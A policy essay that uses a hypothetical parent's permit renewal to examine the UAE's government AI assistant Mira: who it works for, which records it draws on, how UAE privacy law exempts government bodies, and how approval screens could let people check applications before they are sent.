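Sara's son is too young to authorise anyone to act for him. Sara can renew his permit because she is legally his parent and sponsor, and only she can pass that power to Mira. The agency deciding the renewal therefore has to check that Sara may act for her son and that Mira may act for Sara. Even if Sara has properly authorised Mira, that authorisation is not valid for the renewal unless Sara herself may act for her son. Her right to do so can change when he grows up or a court alters her parental rights, so agencies should check it at each application.

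UAE Pass lets each service decide how to serve children and elderly people. Its documentation mentions service centres and help at home, and suggests that a service could let an authorised representative act online for a dependent, with a Canadian government procedure as the model. If every agency builds its own version, Sara may count as her son's representative when Mira deals with the school but not when it deals with the clinic.

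A company that applies for a worker's permit is usually making its own application, even though much of the data is about the worker. The authority the company gives Mira should cover that application but not the worker's own account. Otherwise, a manager could use Mira to look up an employee's clinic appointments. The worker may also want to use Mira to complain about unpaid wages, and both worker and employer would then be seeking help from the same assistant.

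### Whether Mira works for the user

The state is building Mira, which officials call a personal assistant. In 24.ae's report, Al Gergawi described it as a product of the national AI committee, which is pursuing the 50% target. State bodies will also decide many of the applications Mira submits, whereas Sara could expect a consultant she hired not to work for the office that could refuse her application.

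Money is the simplest case. Suppose Sara could choose between a short permit and a longer, more expensive one. A consultant working for her would ask about her plans and might recommend the shorter one. An assistant that fills in the longer permit by default would bring the government more revenue, even if nobody had designed it to.

If a government body refused Sara's application, an independent adviser could tell her that the decision looked wrong and help her challenge it. The government runs Mira, so to do the same Mira would have to criticise another part of that government and perhaps help Sara overturn its decision.

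A person also has no duty to volunteer some facts. Suppose the form asks for Sara's current salary, and she mentions to Mira that she may lose her job next month. A human adviser would give her salary truthfully and keep the remark private. Sara would need to know whether Mira stores her remarks and whether the officials deciding her case can read them.

The best reply is that both sides want a correct application. A form with missing documents wastes the authority's time as well as Sara's. Ali Al Marri, who heads the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, told Al Bayan that Mira will gradually make the government responsible for finding the right agency and following its procedures. Public bodies already advise people whose cases they decide. *An AI-powered smart assistant acting as a spokesperson for a government entity*, Al-Halibi's legal study of the Saudi tax authority's assistant,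 describes a duty on government agencies to explain the law to the people it applies to. Today's intermediaries aren't neutral either, since a typing centre earns a fee from each form and a company's representative works for the company.

This reply is convincing for a routine renewal. Sara wants the authority to have her new address, and the authority has no reason to prefer the old one. The reply fails when more than one application would be correct, as with the two permits, or when Sara and the authority disagree about the result. It also doesn't help determine whether she should apply now or wait for a better salary certificate. Al-Halibi's title calls the tax assistant a spokesperson for the authority, and few taxpayers would expect a spokesperson to plan their appeal. But people who hear that Mira is their personal assistant may well expect that kind of help.

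The conflict could deepen as the programme grows. The UAE Government (2026) also plans for AI systems to make decisions, so one government agent might prepare Sara's application and another assess it, possibly with both running on FedAI. South and colleagues also warn that an identity provider that handles every login can track what a person's agent does across services. If UAE Pass handled every login for Mira, the provider able to track this activity would also be part of the state.

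A week after the launch, Aisha Bin Bishr, who used to head Dubai's digital government office, Smart Dubai, stressed in *Mira is a milestone* that people must control their AI agents (Bin Bishr, 2026). A grant like Sara's would give her a good deal of control, because she could see what Mira may do, narrow it and cancel it. She could forbid Mira to open her medical file, for example. But the grant would not control the quality of Mira's advice, so it would not ensure that Mira tells her about a cheaper permit.

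For that, she would need either a rule that binds Mira's operator or the freedom to choose a different agent. South and colleagues' design does not depend on who built the agent, so a private assistant could in principle receive the same kind of grant. Officials have not said whether they would accept applications from such an assistant.

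## Which records Mira would read, and what law protects them

If Sara doesn't type in her address and salary, Mira has to get them from records held by federal agencies, emirates or private companies. UAE law protects the same information differently depending on who holds it.

### How a record becomes a filled field

Under the collect-once rule, an agency that needs a fact about Sara should get it from the agency that already has it. This only works if agencies agree whose record counts, so the Cabinet approved a policy on digital records alongside the rule. Dubai Media Office reported that the policy makes digital records the official source of core data, and is also meant to ensure continuous data quality and provide a comprehensive guide to the records. It is unclear whether the public will be able to read the guide. If so, Sara could check which register the government relies on for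 her address.

The data-sharing policy is meant to set clear governance rules, but the government's summary gives none of them. One useful rule would limit how much of a record an agency receives. For example, the identity authority may only need to know that Sara has a valid tenancy contract at a certain address, not what rent she pays.

Mira would probably fetch records over the Government Service Bus, the shared connection between government systems. Officials haven't described the steps, but software usually fills a field from a record like this:

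1. The form's designers decide which register supplies the field. For an address, they might choose the emirate's tenancy registry.
2. The software sends that register a request with the person's Emirates ID number and the fact it needs.
3. The register checks that the software may have the fact, finds the record and returns the value, ideally with the date of its last update.
4. The software converts the value to the form's format. The register might store the building and flat number separately, for instance, while the form has one line for both.
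5. The software writes the value into the field, and may show it to the person.

With an ordinary online form, the designers choose once which register to use, and testers can check that choice before anyone uses the form. An AI agent could instead choose a register each time it fills in a form. It might detect that Sara's tenancy contract is newer than her other address record, which a fixed rule could miss. But it might also choose differently for two people with the same records, and testers would find that harder to catch.

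The industry ministry's cut from 275 fields to zero is the government's best example of this approach, but the figure combines several kinds of change. A field can disappear from the investor's screen because the ministry no longer needs the fact, software calculates it from other facts, or a register supplies it. Al Jaber did not say at the launch how many fields were removed for each reason. According to 24.ae, the ministry started by consulting investors and cutting requirements, so it probably no longer needs some of the 275 facts. The ministry also cut the time needed to prepare an exemption request from 15 minutes to one.

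These figures come from one ministry's redesigned services for factory owners, not from Mira. A family's permit may be harder to automate because Sara's renewal depends on several organisations, whereas the industry ministry may already hold much of the information it needs about a factory.

### The records for Sara's renewal

The table below uses the invented requirements of Sara's case and assumes that the old address is in her own residence file.

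| Record | What it would show | Likely holder | Up to date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her son's residence permit | Its number and expiry date | Federal identity authority | Yes |
| Sara's residence file | That she lives in the UAE and sponsors her son | Federal identity authority | No: it lists her old flat |
| Proof of parentage | That he is her son | Federal identity authority, from the birth certificate she gave it earlier | Yes |
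| Tenancy contract | Her new address | The emirate's tenancy registry, such as Ejari in Dubai | Yes |
| Salary record | Her current pay | Her employer, and the labour ministry, which monitors private-sector wages | Yes |

In this version, the authority that decides the renewal also has the wrong address on record. Both addresses come from official digital records, so the policy doesn't specify which one Mira should use unless the records guide ranks them. If the guide named the identity authority as the source for addresses, Mira would comply with the rules by using the old address.

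At the same April meeting, the Cabinet approved a unified digital postal addressing system. This could help standardize how a building's address appears in different registers and make mismatches easier to spot, but it would not show that Sara had moved.

### FedAI and where Mira would process the data

Mira has to pass some of Sara's records to an AI model, which interprets them and works out what to put in the application. Where that model runs and who operates it affect who could see her data.

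CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) reported that Mira should run with support from FedAI, the federal platform for AI agents, which uses government-controlled infrastructure. Agencies can share what they build on the platform. The platform's National AI Gateway will give them a single secure point of access to a range of AI platforms, according to Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations to be powered by Agentic AI*.

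The Government Service Bus would bring Sara's salary from the labour ministry to Mira, and the National AI Gateway would then carry it from Mira to the AI model. The gateway's operator could protect privacy by removing names and ID numbers before a request reaches the model, blocking certain records, and logging which agency sent what. But the operator could also keep a copy of everything. Officials have not said which of these the gateway will do.

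The government also has not said whose model Mira uses. It announced FedAI's first 17 partners on 27 November 2026, and Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reported that they would give agencies access to AI models, platforms and other technology. 24.ae's *17 شريكاً لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في حكومة الإمارات* (2026) described them as companies working in AI, cloud computing, digital infrastructure and advanced models. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) lists six of them: Arabic.AI, e&, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. Two days after the announcement, CairoScene reported that the full list was still unpublished.

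Arabic.AI will contribute its Arabic-language technology, but its model won't necessarily read Sara's records. A partner could also supply servers or security software. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement has been more specific about the emirate's suppliers, announcing that Core42 would provide sovereign cloud services and e& would design data centres (DGE, 2025). These agreements cover Abu Dhabi's systems, so they don't show where FedAI will process data.

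The Cabinet's strategy aims to run at least 90% of AI agent models and systems within secure government infrastructure. How much this protects privacy depends on how the government counts. If agencies had 200 systems, 20 could run elsewhere and the target would still be met. One of those 20 could be a minor tool for drafting press releases or a service that handles millions of people's records. A target based on the amount of personal data would be more informative.

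Officials also call FedAI "sovereign" without defining the word. It probably means at least that the servers are in the UAE. That alone would not keep foreign governments out, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data controlled by a US provider, such as Microsoft, IBM, Oracle or Google, even when the data is stored abroad. The risk is much smaller if the government runs a supplier's model on its own machines and holds the encryption keys, because the supplier then has little data to hand over.

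At its November meeting the Cabinet also approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy, Gulf News reported. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for data, even one from inside the organisation's own network, to confirm who or what sent it and whether that person or program may have that particular data. The tenancy registry would therefore check Mira's identity and permission before releasing Sara's contract, even though the registry and Mira both belong to government. These checks would work best if Mira sent the request under its own name, with narrow permission from Sara.

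### The data-protection law and its exclusion of government

The UAE's general privacy law is Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, in force since January 2022. The UAE government's *Data protection laws* page describes it as an integrated framework to protect "the privacy of individuals in the UAE". The law borrows heavily from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* (2024).

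The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data is used. A controller must collect data for a specific purpose, use no more than it needs, and keep the data accurate. Before using people's data, it must tell them why it wants the data and who it will share it with. By default it also needs their consent, though the law lists many exceptions.

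People also have the right to ask a controller, free of charge, what kinds of data it uses about them and which decisions it has based on automated processing. They can have wrong data corrected "without undue delay". If they dispute a record's accuracy, they can make the controller stop using it while it checks. Sara could use this right to stop the old address from being used before Mira put it in another form.

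Article 18, on automated processing, would be just as relevant. It lets people object to decisions that result from automated processing, particularly those that have legal effects or harm them. They lose this right if they agreed to the automation in a contract, if they gave prior consent, or if another law requires it. Even then, a person who asks for human review should get it, since the article states that duty separately. The law's definition of automated processing includes systems with limited human supervision, so an agency could not necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee approve the AI system's decisions in bulk.

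But Sara can't use any of these rights against a ministry, because Article 2 excludes "Government Data" and "Governmental entities which control or process Personal Data". The exclusion applies regardless of how sensitive the work is, so it covers a list of school absences as well as a border file. A separate exclusion covers personal data held by the security and judicial authorities.

The effect is easiest to see by following one fact. Several organisations may hold a record of Sara's salary, and the law treats their copies differently:

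| Who holds the salary record | Does Decree-Law 45 apply? |
|---|---|
| Her employer, a private company outside the free zones | Yes |
| Her employer, if it is in a free zone with its own data-protection law | No, the zone's law applies |
| Her bank | No, where banking legislation protects the data |
| The labour ministry | No, because it is a government body |
| The government body that runs Mira | No, for the same reason |

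Sara could therefore use Decree-Law 45 to make her employer correct a wrong salary, but not to make the labour ministry correct its copy. The ministry may well have its own correction procedure.

The position of the companies behind FedAI is less clear. Decree-Law 45 applies to companies even when the government owns them, and it places duties on processors, meaning those who handle data on a controller's behalf. A company that runs Mira's AI model could be a processor. But the law also excludes government data, which it doesn't define. If Sara's salary becomes government data once the ministry has it, the exclusion could still apply when the figure is on the company's servers. Her main protection would then be the government's contract with the company, and she is not a party to it. In November, the Cabinet approved a new section of the federal government's financial policies on buying AI,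 which could set standard terms for such contracts.

Even the parts of the law that apply to private companies are hard to enforce. The Cabinet was due to issue detailed regulations by 20 March 2022, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *New data protection law introduced in the UAE* noted. The Cabinet still had not done so by 15 June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' law firm briefing *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data*, and does not appear to have done so by early December. Companies get at least six months to comply after the regulations come out, so that period has not begun either. The UAE Data Office, the regulator meant to hear complaints, never became fully operational.

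In June 2026 the government merged the Data Office into a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, chaired by Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The authority takes over the digital government work of the telecoms regulator TDRA, one of the partners behind UAE Pass. Morgan Lewis expects the authority to finish the regulations and sees the merger as the first real basis for progress.

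That may be right for private companies, but the arrangement is awkward for government data. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the Authority will manage the quality, availability and sharing of government data, oversee the design of digital services, and make sure federal entities comply with standards. It reports directly to the Cabinet. Combining these jobs could help with Sara's address, since one body could make two agencies fix their conflicting records. But the same body would have to promote data sharing and also decide when it had gone too far, while the Cabinet is pressing agencies to connect to Mira quickly.

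### The rules that do bind government bodies

The law limits what government bodies can do with people's data, and it protects health records most firmly. Herbert Smith Freehills noted that health data has its own law, Federal Law 2 of 2019, on the use of information technology in healthcare. It restricts public and private providers from disclosing patient information without the patient's consent. It also generally bars them from storing health data outside the UAE or sending it abroad, unless a ministerial decision allows it. The choice of server is therefore a legal question when Mira helps a patient check a test result, but may be only a matter of policy for a tenancy contract.

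Criminal law covers snooping and leaks. The cybercrime law, Federal Decree-Law 34 of 2021, makes it an offence to obtain, alter or disclose personal electronic data without authorisation. The criminal code also punishes people who reveal secrets they learned through their work, with heavier penalties for public officials. An employee who looked up a neighbour's salary out of curiosity and told a friend could face criminal charges.

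But both offences require that the person acted without permission. If the Cabinet's data-sharing policy allows an agency to read salary records, an employee who reads them for the agency is authorised. The criminal law doesn't cover whether the agency needed the salary at all or should have deleted the figure a year ago. Decree-Law 45 covers those questions for private companies.

Dubai has its own data law for public bodies, Law 26 of 2015, which requires them to classify their data, publish some of it and exchange other parts with each other, while protecting confidential information. If Sara lives in Dubai, this law covers the registry that holds her tenancy contract. The law is mainly meant to get agencies to share data, and was not designed around individual rights such as the right to correct a record.

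The legal publisher Chambers describes the UAE's digital rules as an interlocking framework of federal, emirate and sector laws, but the framework has a gap that Mira would expose. A file such as Sara's residence record is not medical or banking data, so the laws for those sectors do not cover it, and the general privacy law does not apply to the federal body that holds it. Many of the records Mira will need for permits and passports are like this.

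### How European and financial-centre rules differ

The GDPR applies to public authorities as well as companies. European agencies usually don't need a person's consent to use their data, because they can rely on a law or an official task. They still have to keep the data accurate, limit what they use and answer to an independent regulator.

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on data sharing that closely resembles what the collect-once rule allows. Under an agreement between the two agencies, Romania's tax authority had passed self-employed people's declared incomes to the national health insurance fund, which used them to demand contributions. The court held that the agencies should have informed the people concerned. It applied the directive that preceded the GDPR. The GDPR keeps the duty to inform, except where a law expressly provides for the transfer and protects people's interests.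 Under a rule like this, the UAE could still let Mira collect Sara's salary from the labour ministry, but it would have to tell her or pass such a law.

European regulators can also penalize government bodies. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. But the GDPR doesn't cover police work, which falls under separate rules, or national security, which falls outside EU law, and each country can exempt its public bodies from fines. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is also in one way narrower than the UAE's, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

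Oman's data-protection law does not apply to government bodies when they are carrying out their legal duties (Al-Harthy, 2026, *An Overview of Oman's Personal Data Protection Law*). The UAE's exemption is broader, because it covers government bodies whatever they are doing. Saudi Arabia's law includes public entities in its definition of a controller, though with many exceptions, so a Gulf state can evidently bring ministries under a privacy law.

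The UAE rule that comes closest to addressing an agent like Mira is Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own civil and commercial laws. Since 2023 the regulation has covered personal data that companies process with autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, including AI. Companies must tell people when they use such a system on their data. For some high-risk uses, they also need certification and an Autonomous Systems Officer to oversee the system.

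The centre consulted on changes to these rules until 18 July 2026. The proposals would clarify when companies need certification, define the officer's role more precisely and let the centre's data commissioner recognise outside certification schemes (Dayanand, 2026, *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules*). Jacques Visser, the DIFC Authority's chief legal officer, said the rules had to respond to how these technologies are used.

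Regulation 10 doesn't apply to federal agencies, so the government could run Mira without the specific duties that the regulation places on a bank in the centre that uses an AI agent to prepare loan applications. The government could adopt similar duties for FedAI by Cabinet decision, using Regulation 10 as a tested model.

### Surveillance and use by the state itself

Officials may already be able to look up Sara's address, pay, clinic appointments and her son's school absences, but they would probably have to ask several agencies. An assistant that connects to all of them and searches by her Emirates ID number could gather this information in seconds. It would also create a new kind of record, because people's questions reveal things to the government that no form asks for, such as a plan to leave an employer or seek custody of a child.

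Past research gives some basis for the worry that the state might misuse such access. In August 2016 Bill Marczak and John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined text messages that promised Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights activist, secrets about torture in UAE prisons. They found that links in the messages would have used three previously unknown flaws to take control of his iPhone and install spyware, which they traced to the Israeli company NSO Group. They judged that the UAE government was probably the operator, partly because NSO Group sold its product to governments and Mansoor had been a target before. In 2019 the Reuters journalists Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman reported that former US intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and foreign officials.

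In 2021 the UAE's foreign ministry said later press reports that it had used spyware against journalists were false. The Citizen Lab's attribution was a careful inference from technical and circumstantial evidence. These cases concern secret attacks on chosen people's phones and don't show that officials have misused ordinary service records. There is also no evidence that the government is building Mira to watch people. But the cases give critics of the government a reason to want legal limits before it combines more data.

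The government's public answer is mostly about security. Ministers describe FedAI as a secure and sovereign platform. Al Bayan reported that Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince of Dubai and the UAE's Defence Minister, stressed safe and flexible access to AI when the partners joined. The April data-sharing policy is also meant to safeguard privacy. These measures benefit Sara, since good security makes it less likely that a criminal will steal her tenancy contract and use it for fraud.

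Security controls block unauthorised requests, but the government decides which requests are authorised. Encryption keeps out a thief who doesn't have the key, and zero trust stops a program that lacks permission. If the government gave the police permission to search Mira's conversations, the system would check the officer's identity, confirm the permission, decrypt the conversations and hand them over, without any control failing.

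One could argue that Mira changes little, because the state already owns the records and could combine them without an AI agent. A digital system might also reduce abuse because it can log each search, while an official who opens a paper file may leave no trace. But a log only helps if someone outside the agency can read it and act on what they find.

Estonia, which also tries not to ask people for the same data twice, has an online Data Tracker. It shows people which public bodies have looked up their records in the registers connected to it, although investigators' searches can stay hidden. With a similar page, Sara could see that Mira had read her tenancy contract at 9:28 to renew a permit. She could also see if an agency not involved in the renewal had opened it the next day, and ask why.

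## What a person agrees to before an application is sent

A tracker like Estonia's shows people who has read their records, but only afterwards. People also need a say before an AI agent acts for them. When Sara agrees to let Mira renew her son's permit, she could be agreeing to the use of her data, to Mira acting for her, or to the application itself. Submission approval is agreement to one particular application before it goes to the deciding authority.

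### Three agreements behind one button

Consent to the use of data covers which facts Mira may read and for what purpose. Authority covers what Mira may do, within set limits, until the person revokes it. Submission approval covers the finished application, with its particular facts and fee. Although these agreements cover different things, Mira could collect all three with a single button marked "Continue", much as "Continue with UAE PASS" can both log someone in and share their documents.

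Omar, a hypothetical shop owner, has a trade licence that is about to expire. He lets Mira read his lease and last year's licence, and tells it to handle the renewal. Mira copies last year's list of business activities, which includes selling hot food. Omar stopped selling it in the summer, but no government register shows that. Mira has read only the records he allowed and done only what he asked, but he would not have sent this application if he had seen it.

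Omar gave his consent and authority before the application existed, so neither could cover its contents. He could later withdraw either, but that would not recall an application Mira had already sent, and the licensing office might keep the fee.

A request is enough approval when it settles everything important, and asking again would then defeat the purpose of an assistant. Someone who says "pay my 200-dirham parking fine" has left nothing for Mira to fill in. But Omar's request, "renew my licence", leaves the activities, the address and the length of the licence open, and he can't have agreed to answers he hasn't seen.

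### What the federal guide requires

The Arabic guide for agencies from the National Committee for Agentic AI comes closest to a published description of how Mira may ask for approval. The committee launched the guide at a workshop for ministries and federal bodies, which Al Bayan reported on 21 August 2026. Bin Taliah, who gave Mira's timetable three months later, presented the new approach at the workshop.

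According to that report, the guide's principles include explaining the steps to the person and getting their approval "before taking any action". This is much firmer than anything officials said about approval at Mira's launch. The government's phrase "permitted actions" left open who gives the permission, but under the guide at least part of it has to come from the person.

The guide covers several other points that matter to Sara:

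- **Understanding the request:** The assistant should establish what the person means before it starts any procedure.
- **Data:** It should follow the collect-once rule, for documents as well as information.
- **Privacy:** The experience should be secure and protect the person's privacy. Al Bayan's report gives no detailed rules, such as which records an assistant may open.
- **Human support:** In exceptional cases or technical failures, the assistant should pass the person to a specialist employee, along with the full request and the steps already completed, so that they don't have to explain it again.
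- **Corrections:** The person should get a clear result and be able to ask about it, correct it or object.

Taken literally, "any action" in the guide would include fetching Sara's tenancy contract and asking the labour ministry for her salary, so she would have to approve each of these before Mira started the application. An agency could instead read the phrase as requiring one approval, in which Sara agrees to Mira's plan to collect her records, fill in the renewal and send it. That would satisfy the guide's wording, but she would never see the address.

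Al Bayan's report lists the principles in order, from explaining the steps to approval and then carrying out the service. This order is weak evidence for the second reading, because the report only summarises the guide. A clearer rule would require the person to approve the final version of any application that Mira writes.

Bin Taliah's remarks at the workshop could push agencies towards fewer checks. He said people want a result rather than a series of procedures, and that the government should judge an assistant by whether it completes the service, not by how many messages it exchanges. According to Saseendran, he also said at the launch that Mira would process requirements "proactively". These remarks don't rule out an approval screen, but a team that wants to show how little work it leaves people may be tempted to cut it, even though it is the only screen where they could catch a mistake.

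### The passport renewal with one step left

TAG 91.1 reported at the launch that Mira will cut Emirati passport renewal from four steps to one, and from five minutes to two. The station didn't explain what counts as a step or whose time is counted in the two minutes.

The remaining step could be the request, in which case the person says "renew my passport" and Mira does the rest. It could also be the approval, if the government doesn't count the request as a step. Only the second version would fit the guide. Even then, the screen might show the whole application or just "Renew passport?" and a button, since either would count as one step.

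Two minutes is long enough to check an application properly. Most adults can read 200 words in about a minute, and a passport renewal needs fewer than that. The screen could show the photograph, the spelling of the person's name in Latin letters, the delivery address and the fee. The holder can quickly spot a wrong photograph or a misspelt name, either of which would be tedious to fix after the passport is printed.

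A passport is also an easier case than Sara's, because the federal identity authority issues passports and should already have most of what it needs.

### Systems that already act for people

Abu Dhabi's AutoGov system may act without a new request each time. The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) launched it in October 2025 as part of TAMM, the emirate's app for more than 1,100 public and private services. The department described AutoGov as a self-learning system that autonomously manages recurring tasks, such as licence renewals, bill payments and healthcare appointments.

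If AutoGov pays this month's bill without being asked, it presumably relies on a standing permission. A resident probably switches on automatic payment, and AutoGov then pays when it detects that a bill is due. The department's announcement doesn't say what residents have to confirm, either at the start or before each payment. It also doesn't say how many people use AutoGov.

Standing permission suits an electricity bill, because the payee stays the same and the amount is usually similar. A cap on the amount makes it safer. If Omar normally pays about 400 dirhams a month, he could let the system pay anything up to 600. If a meter fault then led to a bill for 4,000, the system wouldn't pay it until he had looked at it.

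A licence renewal is riskier. If Omar had given a standing permission in January, the system would renew his hot-food activity in the autumn, and again every year until he noticed. His permission would still be valid even though the facts behind it had changed. One remedy is to show him last year's details before each renewal and ask whether they are still right, which would restore a short form of submission approval.

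People use Ukraine's Diia.AI by making a request in a chat. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, cite it as an assistant that already carries out government services this way. Ukraine's digital ministry opened it for public testing in September 2025 on the web portal of the state service Diia. More than 20 million people use Diia, but that figure is for the app and portal as a whole, not the AI assistant.

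The assistant's first service was an income certificate. The user logs in, asks for the certificate in the chat, and receives it in their Diia account. For a service like this, the request can largely serve as approval, because the certificate shows what is in the state's income records without changing them. If it covers the wrong period, the user can discard it and ask for another.

For a residence permit, the chat would lead to a decision about someone's life. An exchange that is long enough for a certificate could therefore be too short for a permit, even if the software is equally reliable at both.

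### Whether consent to the state can be free

Sara can press "No" on any of these screens, but she may not realistically be able to refuse. Recital 43 of the GDPR says that consent should not be a valid basis for using someone's data where there is a clear imbalance between that person and the data controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. Recitals explain how to interpret a law but are not binding. The GDPR doesn't govern UAE ministries, and the UAE's own Decree-Law 45 exempts them, but the reasoning doesn't depend on either law.

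The argument is that a "yes" counts as consent only if the person could have said no without suffering for it. Sara's son needs a valid permit to stay in the country. If she refuses and the permit lapses, the family could face fines, and he might have to leave. If Mira were the only way to renew it, she could say yes just to keep her son with her, so her answer would not show that she is happy for an AI agent to read her salary. A citizen who refuses might miss a holiday because of an expired passport, but would not lose the right to live in the UAE.

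Under Recital 43, consent is also presumed not to be free if people cannot agree separately to different uses of their data where separate consent would be appropriate. This is a reason against using a single "Continue" button for every use. Sara might let Mira read her tenancy contract for this renewal but object to the government keeping her conversation to improve the assistant.

The usual reply is that people keep a real choice as long as they can still go to a staffed counter or fill in an ordinary form. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives a similar example in its 2020 guidelines on consent. A landowner needs permits from her municipality and the provincial government, which ask whether they may merge her files so that she doesn't have to send everything twice. The board concludes that she can consent freely, because the two governments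 will process her applications separately if she refuses.

By that reasoning, Sara could freely choose Mira if the authority would also accept an application she made herself. But the other route has to work nearly as well. If Mira takes two minutes and the counter has a three-week wait, someone whose permit expires on Friday has no real choice. Neither does someone whose alternative is a typing centre they can't afford.

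The reply also works better for some agreements than for others. Sara can avoid giving Mira authority to act for her by going to a counter, but her data may still be shared, because under the collect-once rule the employee there could draw on the same records. If agencies will use her address whatever she says, the government should tell her so and name the rule that allows it, rather than show her a consent button that suggests she has a choice.

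The government does not appear to have promised to keep counters or ordinary forms once Mira covers every service. Under the guide, an employee takes over in exceptional cases and failures. That would help someone whose request Mira could not complete, but it doesn't give anyone the right to avoid Mira from the start.

After the launch, Al Hammouri told Al Bayan that Mira would not replace employees and would free them for complex decisions and exceptional cases. Bakhit, who also spoke to Al Bayan, expected it to ease the pressure on service centres. These are individuals' predictions, and the counters could close even if employees keep their jobs. Abu Dhabi already offers another form of human help through TAMM's mobile help centres, which are pods where live staff appear as holograms and guide people in Arabic or English. But Dubai announced in December 2021 that its government had gone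 fully paperless, which shows that officials are willing to retire an old way of doing things.

The argument from unequal power is weakest when applied to submission approval. Sara may have no real choice about applying, but she wants the application to be right, so she still gains from checking it. Similarly, a patient with little choice about having a knee operation should still check that the surgeon has marked the correct knee.

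### How carefully people check

An approval screen only catches mistakes if people look at it. Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers, who were early users of AI agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

That figure doesn't show that they failed to check. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a careful programmer would have approved about as many. But Anthropic described approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention. It responded by having an AI system screen actions so that users would see fewer requests.

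Anthropic had also used records of real sessions to study how people's habits change with experience, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code work without asking for permission in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

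Sara can't supervise Mira like that. A programmer can watch an agent work for several minutes and undo a bad change, but software can submit an application in a second. She would also use Mira far less often than a programmer uses a coding agent. She would therefore see few approval screens, which might protect her from fatigue but would also give her less practice at spotting errors.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, an experiment closer to her situation, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people easily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible.

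This gives reason to doubt that agreeing to a plan is enough under the federal guide. Every step in a plan for Sara's renewal would be correct, so the plan would look plausible. The mistake would be in the address, which appears only when Mira fills in the application.

None of these studies measures how often people approve a government application without reading it. To find out, the UAE could give 200 volunteers a finished application about themselves with one planted error, such as an old address, and count how many would send it. It could do this before March 2027. Testing two versions of the screen would show which one helps people catch the error. The approval rate alone couldn't show this, because it would be 100% if everyone approved without reading.

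For now, the evidence favours asking for approval less often. If Sara had to approve the plan, each of five records, the payment and the submission, she would tap eight times for one renewal, and the most important screen would come near the end and look like the others.

### Which actions need which approval

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing on how public services and businesses should prepare for AI agents, recommends that the service receiving an agent's request set its own limits, including spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible. The person should then get a receipt and a way to challenge what the agent did.

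It matters that the receiving service asks the question, because if Mira has misread a record, a summary written by Mira may repeat the mistake or leave it out. The identity authority could instead show Sara the data it has received, perhaps on the UAE Pass confirmation screen that comes with a face check. This would also work with private agents. Parazzoli and Monge note that people already paste government links into ChatGPT and ask it to sort out procedures or even carry them out. Loosemore warns that an agent working inside someone's browser or app may look exactly like the customer.

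For Mira, the limits might look like this:

| Kind of action | Example | Approval beforehand | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, changes nothing | Looking up a test score or getting an income certificate | The request itself | The result |
| Routine, easy to undo | Moving a clinic appointment | The request, if it names the new time | A notice with a way to undo it |
| Routine, repeated | Paying an electricity bill | Standing permission with a cap and an end date | A receipt for each payment |
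| Costly | Renewing a residence permit or trade licence | Submission approval of the finished application and fee | A copy of what the authority received |
| Irreversible or nearly so | Cancelling a residence permit or closing a company | Submission approval, then a fresh confirmation requested by the deciding authority | A receipt and, where possible, a delay before the change takes effect |

Which row applies can depend on timing. Sara's renewal is normally a costly action, because she can correct the application and try again if the authority rejects it. If her son's permit expires tomorrow, she may not have time to try again, so the stricter check would be worth the extra minute.

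### Sara's approval screen

Sara can ask for the renewal in a chat, but a chat is a poor place to approve it because a "yes" typed under a long message could refer to any part of that message. UK government design guidance, *Principles for using conversational and deterministic UI*, recommends conversation for finding out broadly what someone wants. In its example, a client talks to a financial adviser about general goals, then fills in a form about income and assets, and finally signs an agreement. Fixed screens suit the later stages because they offer explicit choices with predictable results.

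Sara's screen could be titled "Renew your son's residence permit", with a line underneath saying that Mira has not sent anything yet. Every entry here is invented:

| Part of the application | What Sara sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Her son's name, with Sara as his sponsor | Identity authority |
| Home address | **Two records disagree. Choose one:** the new flat, or the old flat | Tenancy registry, updated this year; identity authority, updated three years ago |
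| Monthly salary | The amount on her latest record | Labour ministry, last month |
| Length of permit | **Choose one:** the shorter or the longer permit, with the fee for each | Sara's choice |
| Who will decide | The identity authority | |
| Buttons | "Send this application", "Change something", "Ask a member of staff", "Don't send" | |

Mira doesn't select an address or a permit length in advance, and the "Send" button stays inactive until Sara has chosen both. She therefore has to decide on the address, where the records disagree. The rest of the application requires very little from her, and she could still skim it.

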